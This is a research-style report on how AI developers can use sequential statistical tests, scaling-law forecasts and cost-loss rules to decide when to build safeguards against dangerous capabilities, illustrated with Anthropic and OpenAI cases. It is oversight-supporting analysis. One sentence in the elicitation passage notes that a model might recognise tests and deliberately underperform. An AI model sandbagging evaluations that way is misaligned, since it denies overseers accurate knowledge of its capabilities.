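Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using change detection of this kind on AI systems after release, when users, tools and the model itself may all change. Early results are mixed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, to conversations of declining quality with two other models. The rules caught the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination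 Onset* (2026), a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed measurements took 41 tokens to detect that a model had begun making things up, far longer than the theoretical minimum. A developer would need to know how a model's scores normally vary, and might have to learn this again for every new kind of model.

CUSUM can also help estimate when a past change happened. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied it and a related method to training snapshots to find when models began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For one group of 34 grammar tests, the average dates from the two methods differed by about 15 percent.

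### Which hypothesis should be the default

So far, the developer has assumed that the model is no more capable than its predecessor and has waited for evidence against this. It could instead assume that the model has reached the alert threshold until tests show otherwise. Suppose it runs 100 tasks once, with the threshold at 50 percent and a 5 percent error rate. Under the first assumption, it raises the alarm only if the model passes at least 59 tasks, while under the second, it clears the model only if it passes 41 or fewer. If the model passes between 42 and 58, the safeguard goes ahead only under the second assumption.

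The default also determines who gains from better testing. Under "safe", a developer that tests very little will rarely have to act, because a small test can hardly ever prove danger. Under "not shown safe", the same developer has to build safeguards it may not need, so it has a reason to pay for 500 tasks, which narrow the undecided range to roughly 46 to 54 percent.

Repeated testing has the opposite effect under the second default, because each new test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. If the model is exactly at the threshold and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, five independent tests have a 23 percent chance of doing so at least once. The corrections for repeated looks then protect against rerunning the test until the model passes.

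*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that in studies of dangerous capabilities, a miss is worse than a false alarm. It recommends at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety (which takes about 265 tasks in the running example) and only light correction for testing many hypotheses. It also says that researchers should have to demonstrate safety by showing that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand, and should not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers may choose to assess too many models in depth rather than too few.

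The main drawback of this default is unnecessary safeguards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, acknowledges that its cautious statistical bound may force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Under that bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the model in the example would need 37 or fewer passes to be cleared, instead of 41 or fewer. The bound is much looser when successes are rare. If a model fails all 100 tasks, Hoeffding's bound shows only that its true success rate is below about 12 percent, while an exact calculation puts it below 3 percent.

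Some dangers are too rare for a benchmark of practical size to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1 percent rate of harmful output with 95 percent confidence takes 299 attempts with no failures. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

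Better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra tasks. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failure of this campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm. Neither approach helps much if a model recognises tests and underperforms, because all its answers then reflect that one decision.

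Zhou and colleagues test two opposing hypotheses while an auditor searches for kinds of questions on which an AI system performs below an agreed standard. The first is that no such weakness exists, and the second is that the auditor's search will find one. The auditor can reject the first at any time, but the researchers prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second before the planned search is over. Weak auditors often passed systems that had weaknesses. A developer could use the same design to look for dangerous tasks on which a model performs too well. The developer could then raise an alarm at any point, but could clear the model only after completing the planned search.

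When a safeguard takes long to build, the better default seems to be to require it unless tests show that the model is safe. A model far below the threshold, such as one that passes only 20 of 100 tasks, is easy to clear, so most false alarms will involve models near the threshold. The developer should probably be preparing for those anyway. The case for it is weaker for rare dangers that no feasible test can rule out, because the default would require the safeguard for almost every model.

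### Use in AI evaluation

Recent research on sequential testing of AI models has mostly aimed to save money, which also helps with triggers because developers can test more often if each test costs less. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to past results from 206 models that handle images and text. They dropped any model that was clearly scoring below 60 and stopped testing the others once they knew the score to within 2 points. On average, this took 30 percent of the full task set. Their method distinguished the models in 76 percent of 1,000 pairs, compared with 55 percent for a fixed test of 1,200 tasks.

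Pairs of models less than 1.2 points apart usually needed the full set. A survey, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), notes that close comparisons may need nearly every task. A developer should therefore expect to save a lot of testing while a model is far from the threshold and much less as it gets close.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent and changed the average score by only 0.6 percentage points. However, it controls the width of the interval around the estimate, not the false-alarm rate. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time. The software is more cautious about stopping when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of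 the time, because a single success may be the important finding, but none of the nine main trials had a success rate that low.

Zhou and colleagues tested their auditing method on science questions, with an artificial weakness in chemistry. An auditor that knew where to look could detect the weakness within 15 to 25 answers, and no version of the method reported a weakness that wasn't there. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses e-values to build intervals that stay valid however often the results are checked. Hsu and Shekhar also tried to choose the most informative questions, but picking at random sometimes worked better.

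All four studies used ordinary benchmarks, a clinical-records system or synthetic data. None tried the methods as a trigger for safeguards during the training of a leading model, when scores are changing and few test tasks cover the most serious dangers.

Developers' published evaluations do not appear to use these methods. The Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' analysis says only that they may report error margins or confidence intervals, and does not mention correcting for repeated looks. Pilditch writes that evaluators still mostly report a single average without measuring its uncertainty. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) already handles related tasks and paired comparisons, so the calculations are not the obstacle. Developers could also publish how many times they ran each test and which results they discarded. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model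 passed on its first attempt or its fifth.

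## Predicting when a model will cross a threshold

A test can only measure a model that already exists. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the developer may have to start before any model comes near the alert threshold, based on a prediction of future scores from past ones. When extrapolating a short way on ordinary benchmarks, the best methods are off by only a few percentage points. They have been much less accurate at predicting when a model will reach a given score, and at predicting dangerous abilities in particular.

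### The S-shaped curve

Test scores can't fall below zero or rise above 100 percent. As training compute grows, they usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

Here C is the compute, a sets where the rise happens and b sets how steep it is. The odds are the score divided by one minus the score, so a score of 20 percent has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by e^b. If e^b is four, successive tenfold increases raise a model's score from 1.5 percent to 6, 20, 50 and then 80 percent. On multiple-choice tests, researchers first rescale the scores so that random guessing scores zero.

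A rise from 1.5 to 6 percent takes the same growth in compute as one from 20 to 50 percent, even though it looks trivial by comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that failing to appreciate this was one reason Todd's own early forecasts were too slow.

### From compute to score

The two-stage method uses a series of small models to predict a larger model's score on a task. The developer first fits a curve for how loss falls as compute grows, usually a power law such as L = E + A/C^α, where L is loss, C is compute and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The developer then fits a second curve, often S-shaped, that relates loss to task score. For a planned large model, the first curve gives the expected loss, and the second converts that loss into an expected score. The method's main attraction is that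 loss falls smoothly even while task scores are still at chance, but any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the middle step and fitted scores directly to compute:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

If a tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of a model's score, a score of 25 percent will rise to 50 percent after one such increase and to 71 percent after two.

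The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curves to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct method's predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percent of the true score, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-stage method. The 2.0 percent figure probably covers only the multiple-choice tests, because the direct method's average error over all twelve benchmarks was 4.7 percent. Its error was 9.7 percent on the GSM8K maths problems and 13.4 percent on one of the two programming tests.

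These are good results over a useful range, since a 6.7-fold increase in compute would take about 14 months if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. But every model in the main experiment had the same data and the same training recipe, which no leading developer keeps fixed for that long, and none had any post-training.

Part of the difficulty comes from how tests turn probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies this on multiple-choice tests, where the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 3 percent and the best wrong option 2 percent, while a larger model gives them 6 and 7 percent. The larger model gives the correct option a higher probability but gets the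 question wrong, although the small model got it right. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the size of this effect using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. The share fell to 40 percent when they compared the correct answer with the listed wrong ones, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

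Other evidence suggests that smooth trends are the exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear law in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61 percent may follow a different curve, but a forecaster would have to know in advance which one. Changing the training data is a particular problem. According to a review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same pretraining loss have matching abilities even if they differ in size or architecture, provided they were pretrained on the same data.

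Newer methods get more information from each model. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step. The researchers calculate 80 such measures and choose the one that extrapolates best on the early part of the training run.

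They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using snapshots from the first 6 percent of a pretraining run to predict ten benchmark scores at the end. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. That would be a very early warning, but the result comes from one small model and fairly easy multiple-choice tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to continue the score curves. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were on average 44 percent better than those from logistic curves.

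### Learning from other developers' models

A developer has only a few models of its own to fit a curve to, but it can also use everyone else's. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 public models from 21 families. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks, such as general knowledge, maths and programming.
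2. Find the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 percent.
3. Check how these combined measures grow with compute. Within each family they rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, though some families gained more from the same compute than others.
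4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the combined measures to the score on the harder task of interest.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. They fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the scores of 30 that had used more. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves only to even weaker models. Their predictions were far more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They also published their curves in advance and checked them four months later against 20 new models, with good results. They used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on two tests of models working as agents, but this is weak evidence because they held out only one or two models on each test.

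The average model may be the wrong target for a safety forecast, since the danger depends on the most that anyone can get out of a given base model. A better target is the limit that Zhang and colleagues estimated for the best post-trained models. For a model pretrained with 10^24 operations, their S-shaped curves put the limit at 54 percent on hard maths and 83 percent on following instructions. When they checked the curves against later models, the average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The check covered only amounts of compute already present in the older data, so it tests how well the curves hold over time but not how well they extend to larger models.

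### Extrapolating over release dates

To get a date from any of these curves, a forecaster has to assume how fast the inputs will grow. The simplest solution is to use the model's release date as the input. The release date has no direct effect on ability, but it is a proxy for more compute and better methods combined, and outsiders know it even when a company keeps its compute secret.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores. Each method started from either compute or release date, and predicted the score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability: a combined benchmark score like Ruan's, or an Elo rating calculated from users' choices between pairs of answers. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they repeatedly fitted each method to older models and predicted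 the scores of the best newer ones. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The lowest error was 8.2 points, but some of the test periods were only two months long. The researchers acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

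They then forecast when AI agents would reach a score of 1, the level of human experts, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Under a policy of preparing for the best guess, staff would have started very late, because the top score had already passed 1 by the end of 2025.

### A worked crossing date

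A hypothetical developer sets its capability threshold at 60 percent on a hacking test. Its last three models scored 1.5, 6 and 20 percent, and each had ten times the effective compute of the one before. It finished the newest model on 1 January 2027. The scores fit an S-shaped curve on which the odds of success quadruple with every tenfold increase in effective compute.

A score of 20 percent has odds of 0.25 and a score of 60 percent has odds of 1.5, so the odds have to grow sixfold. With the odds quadrupling for each tenfold increase in effective compute, that takes ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.29 tenfold increases, or about 20 times the compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the score will reach 60 percent after 1.29 years, in mid-April 2028.

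To turn this date into a probability distribution, the developer has to estimate how wrong each input could be. The general formula is

years to crossing = ln(odds at threshold / odds now) / (b × g),

where b is the steepness of the curve and g is the number of tenfold increases a year. Suppose the developer puts the standard error at 25 percent for b, since it has only three models, and at 35 percent for g. If the newest score comes from 100 unrelated tasks, noise in the score adds an error of about 14 percent in the distance to the threshold. When the errors are independent, they combine to √(0.25² + 0.35² + 0.14²), or about 45 percent. Because the inputs multiply and divide, it is reasonable to treat the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

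The 80 percent interval then runs from late September 2027 to mid-April 2029. The middle column of the table shows the chance of crossing the threshold by each date. The last column adds a one-in-four chance that a new training method doubles the pace of progress from the start.

| Crossing by | If the trend continues | With a one-in-four chance of doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 2% | 8% |
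| 1 January 2028 | 28% | 42% |
| 1 July 2028 | 63% | 71% |
| 1 January 2029 | 83% | 87% |

The possible new method moves the median date only about two months earlier, but it makes a crossing within six months more than four times as likely. For a safeguard with a six-month lead time, the chance of an early crossing matters more than the median date. That chance depends heavily on a guess about future methods, which can't be derived from a fitted curve.

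### Rare behaviours

As more people use a model, its rare failures become more likely to appear. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test of 1,000 prompts and still answer one when it receives millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from the small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

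The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts. On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 5. Two more tenfold increases each multiply it by 5/6, which gives 3.47, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a chance of about one in 3,000.

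Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst prompt, 72 percent of forecasts across all sample sizes were that close. The average error was still about fiftyfold, so a minority must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

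A tenfold error is large for a benchmark score, but it can be small enough for deciding whether a filter that works in testing will fail under heavy use. The method assumes that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Attackers who learn from their failures would break that assumption, and an update to the model could too.

### How forecasts have turned out

Two sets of forecasts for about the end of 2025 allow a comparison of fitted trends with human judgement. Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts from fitted trends in February 2025. At about the same time, a group called AI Digest surveyed 421 people for their forecasts, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. For two tests, Pimpale and colleagues gave a low forecast for agents with simple software and a high forecast for agents with the best available software.

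| Benchmark | Fitted trend | Median survey forecast | Top score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% to 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 55% to 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The survey did better than the trend on research tasks and slightly worse on software bugs. Its respondents predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and the result was 40.7. Both the survey and the trend predicted much too low a score on hacking, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Survey respondents were mostly early-career people in AI who expected fast progress, so they don't represent forecasters in general.

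Todd's October 2026 review covers a longer period and more kinds of forecaster. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
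| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, at end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both benchmarks and still missed by a wide margin. On FrontierMath, the real score was 62 percentage points above the forecast, or 33 times higher in terms of odds. The faster progress since 2024 did continue, but Todd explains that this was uncertain in early 2025 and that many of the forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one.

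Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high. The survey's respondents also overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

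The record is strong evidence that recent forecasts underestimated how fast capabilities would improve, but weaker evidence that the next ones will. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and their misses are not independent. A single acceleration in AI progress would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction, so 18 months of forecasts amount to little more than one test. A forecaster who now makes a large correction could overestimate the pace if progress returns to an earlier rate.

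### Why dangerous capabilities are harder to predict

The survey also asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025. For three of these, the median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the conditions for an increase in all three. The average squared error of these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to prove much. The largest error was on weapons, where many respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

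Forecasters have very little data on such abilities. Few models are at the frontier at any time, and most score near zero on the hardest tests until shortly before they become dangerous. Curves fitted to such low scores are unreliable. On the curve in the worked example, going from one pass to three passes in 100 tasks takes nearly ten months of progress, but a model with a true success rate of 2 percent could easily get either result by luck. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models scoring less than 5 percentage points above chance for a similar reason. A developer that did the same with a weapons test might have no data left to fit.

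Gathering more data points is expensive. Patel and colleagues note that tests at the frontier may need human experts or an external experiment. A months-long laboratory trial with novices yields only one point on the curve, and the developer can't repeat it for 47 old models, as Ruan and colleagues did with standard benchmarks. The proxy measures that Patel and colleagues propose would cost much less, because the model only has to read an expert's solution. For a biological weapon, however, writing down that solution would itself be hazardous. Nobody has yet tried the method on agents.

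Methods also change faster than forecasters can collect results. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their trends mainly to models from before reasoning training became common, and warned that their forecasts could therefore underestimate the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates a general capability score at 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But it notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the trend may already have changed. Even pretraining loss, the smoothest of these quantities, began to fall much faster at OpenAI in 2026.

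The date also depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the model's best performance. With simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system built on the same model fixed 62 percent. As a result, Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for when agents would reach 90 percent was March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 without it. An outside attacker could use the better software as soon as it exists, so a safety forecast based on the simple version could be almost two years late.

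Finally, unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed scoring rule, a capability threshold depends on a company's judgement and its current policy. In persuasion, the fourth area in the survey, the median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

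## Acting on a forecast before the threshold is reached

A developer can turn a forecast into a trigger by deciding in advance how likely a threshold crossing must be before staff start building the safeguard. This works even if the forecast isn't very accurate. Farmers, airlines and road crews make similar decisions using uncertain weather forecasts, and meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions.

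### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that gritting a road costs $1,000 and that ice on an ungritted road causes $8,000 of damage. If the chance of ice is 20 percent, doing nothing costs $1,600 on average, so gritting is worthwhile. If the chance is 10 percent, doing nothing costs only $800, and the road crew should take the risk. The two choices cost the same at 1,000/8,000, or 12.5 percent. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the general rule:

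act if probability of the event > cost of acting / loss avoided.

The fraction on the right is the cost-loss ratio, which is often low. Richardson cites estimates of 12.5 percent for gritting roads, 2 to 5 percent for protecting orchards and 3 percent for drying raisins.

For a safeguard, the event is a model crossing the capability threshold before the safeguard is ready:

start work if probability of a crossing within the lead time > cost of acting early / loss avoided.

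The developer will probably need the safeguard eventually, so the only drawbacks of acting early are those it could avoid by waiting, such as slower research, extra computation, wrongly blocked customers and parts that staff later have to rebuild. The loss avoided is the damage from a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that an unprotected model leads to one and by the share of that risk that the safeguard removes. If the developer reviews its forecast only every three months, it should add three months to the lead time, because work that doesn't start at one review will be delayed by at least three months.

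Richardson notes that the rule assumes people can quantify the consequences and care only about their average costs in the long run. Neither assumption fits a catastrophe well, and a cautious developer would act at a lower probability than the ratio. The forecasts also have to be calibrated, so that events given a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Meteorologists can check this against many past forecasts and correct any bias, but AI developers have crossed far too few thresholds to do the same.

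### Two safeguards with different triggers

The hypothetical developer in the previous section had a model that scored 20 percent on a hacking test on 1 January 2027, and the capability threshold was 60 percent. After allowing for a possible new training method, the developer estimated an 8 percent chance of crossing the threshold within six months and a 42 percent chance within a year.

Suppose a developer is considering two safeguards. One is a monitoring system that blocks suspicious activity, which staff can set up in two months and switch off at any time. The other is a security overhaul to protect the model's weights, which takes a year and slows research. The developer estimates that if a model crosses the threshold unprotected, there is a 1 percent chance of a theft that causes $100 billion of damage. It expects the overhaul to halve that chance, which would reduce the expected loss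 by $500 million.

| | Monitoring | Security overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 2 months | 12 months |
| Cost of acting early | $2 million | $150 million |
| Loss avoided | $100 million | $500 million |
| Trigger probability | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of a crossing within the lead time | Under 0.1% | 42% |
| When to start | Early March 2027 | Immediately |

The overhaul has a much higher trigger probability, but it has to start first because it takes so much longer. The developer is already about two months late in starting it, because the forecast chance of a crossing reaches 30 percent at the end of October 2027. A 2 percent trigger for both safeguards would have brought the overhaul forward by another six months, at great expense, while a 30 percent trigger for both would leave the model unmonitored long after monitoring had become worthwhile.

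Richardson found a similar pattern in real forecasts of rain five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast helped only users with cost-loss ratios between about 20 and 60 percent. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a suitable probability at which to act. A developer with several safeguards would likewise gain more from a probability than from a single alarm.

The least reliable number in the example is the 1 percent chance of a disastrous theft. If the chance is 3 percent, the trigger for the overhaul falls to 10 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the overhaul isn't worth starting early even if a crossing is certain. The decision depends less on the forecast. Without the possible new training method, the chance of a crossing within a year is 28 percent, just below the trigger, but the developer could still wait only about a week before starting.

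### Partial versions in use

Companies' published policies contain parts of such a rule. Google sets its alert thresholds to give warning when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. This builds a prediction into the threshold, which Google can move if progress speeds up. But the alert still depends on what the current model can do, and Google does not say what probability it means by "might".

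The alert, like the buffer in Google's 2024 framework, allows for the time between assessments but not for the time needed to build a safeguard. After an alert, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's disclosures.

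An alert would be more useful if it came with an estimate of the time remaining. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's tests, Phuong (2024) said very little work was under way on this and suggested measuring, in bits, how much help a model needs to complete a task. A person who picks the best of eight options for the model supplies three bits. If successive models, released six months apart, needed 30, 22 and 14 bits of help, a model that needed none would be about ten months away at that rate.

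METR's template for developers behind the leading edge uses forecasts more directly. The developer estimates how much training compute its models would need to exceed the early thresholds. It discusses these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months and regularly updates its chief executive and staff on when a model may reach the thresholds. The forecasts help people prepare but don't require them to, and the stricter rules take effect only when a model reaches the thresholds.

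A later part of the template requires the developer, before scaling up a leading model, to argue that the next round of training will not take the model past any hazardous threshold for which safeguards are missing. The argument draws on test results and scaling laws, and a third party has to approve it. A prediction alone can therefore stop training, which is close to a true forecast trigger. But it does not start early work on the safeguard, so a developer that first discovers the problem when it asks for approval will have to wait out the safeguard's whole lead time. METR warns that this part of the template may not be adequate for leading developers.

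### Anthropic's early start in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which aim to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make weapons of mass destruction. The protections include classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers and block dangerous help. There are also more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them under these limits, which gives staff a better chance of noticing.

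Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold for biological and similar weapons. But that model had improved on related tests, and Anthropic expected later ones to approach or cross the threshold soon. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company therefore decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed they were necessary. Staff wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start finding faults in them early.

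That decision rested on an informal forecast. Anthropic published no probability or date and had not committed in advance to act on such a prediction.

The other decision came with the release of Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it activated the protections as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Such a precaution differs from a forecast trigger because it responds to uncertainty about an existing model rather than the chance that a future one will cross the threshold.

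### OpenAI's public warnings

In 2023, OpenAI said it would forecast risks so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures". Its 2025 framework instead ties the required safeguards to thresholds that a model has reached, but the company has sometimes acted because it expected a threshold to be reached.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. In December, the company said it was planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. A similar warning about biological weapons came in June 2025, one month before OpenAI released a model rated High in that area.

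Both warnings proved correct, but they came only a month or two ahead. OpenAI may have started preparing before it spoke publicly. The warnings are also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem, because OpenAI decides when to release its models and how to rate them.

### Disaster relief released on a forecast

Some humanitarian organisations release money when a forecast of a flood, drought or cyclone passes a trigger set in advance. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2015) describes a way to choose actions that fit into the hours or months between a warning and a disaster, while accounting for the risk of acting in vain.

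*Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) judges such a system by its hit rate, the share of disasters it warns of, and its false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings not followed by a disaster. In one of the paper's cases, a disaster strikes every five years on average and causes $1,000 of damage, which an agency can prevent by spending $200 beforehand. Over a century, never preparing and preparing every year each cost about $20,000.

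Suppose the system issues 20 warnings in that century, of which 12 are correct and 8 are false, and misses the other 8 disasters. Its hit rate is 60 percent and its false-alarm ratio is 40 percent. Acting on every warning and suffering the missed disasters costs 20 × $200 + 8 × $1,000 = $12,000. Perfect forecasts would cost $4,000, so the system achieves half of the possible saving. With the same hit rate, it would still save money if 70 percent of its warnings were false, and would break even at 80 percent.

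Real weather forecasts can be useful at a similar level of accuracy. At best, the yes-or-no rain forecasts that Richardson examined achieved about 40 percent of the possible saving. This means that they predicted rain for a larger share of wet days than of dry days, by about 40 percentage points.

A good system can still lose money for years. In the example, a decade has an 11 percent chance of passing without a disaster, in which case an agency that never prepared would have spent nothing. MacLeod and colleagues simulated a million sequences of disasters and warnings for each combination of hit rate and false-alarm ratio. In these simulations, a system based on seasonal forecasts, with one decision a year, might need more than a decade to show its value with any confidence. MacLeod and colleagues also note that organisations have rarely applied the full method, partly because they lack good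 estimates of forecast accuracy, costs and losses.

An AI developer has even less chance than a flood agency to learn from experience, because it crosses each threshold only once. One false alarm is very little evidence about whether its rule for acting on forecasts is good. But a false alarm tends to waste less for the developer. The agency may have spent its money for nothing if a flood doesn't come, whereas if a model doesn't cross the threshold this year, a later one may well cross it, so the developer will probably need the safeguard later anyway.

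### Arguments over acting early

The main argument for acting on a forecast is that safeguards take months to build and test. Anthropic was developing its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. It also invited outsiders to attack an early version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not yet require them. A company that waited for a positive test would have to do this work when it already had a dangerous model.

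Holding the model back until the safeguards are ready doesn't protect its weights from theft, and it is expensive. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards in the summer of 2026 had come at great cost and delayed its research. Its largest reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August. A developer should count such delays among the losses that early action avoids.

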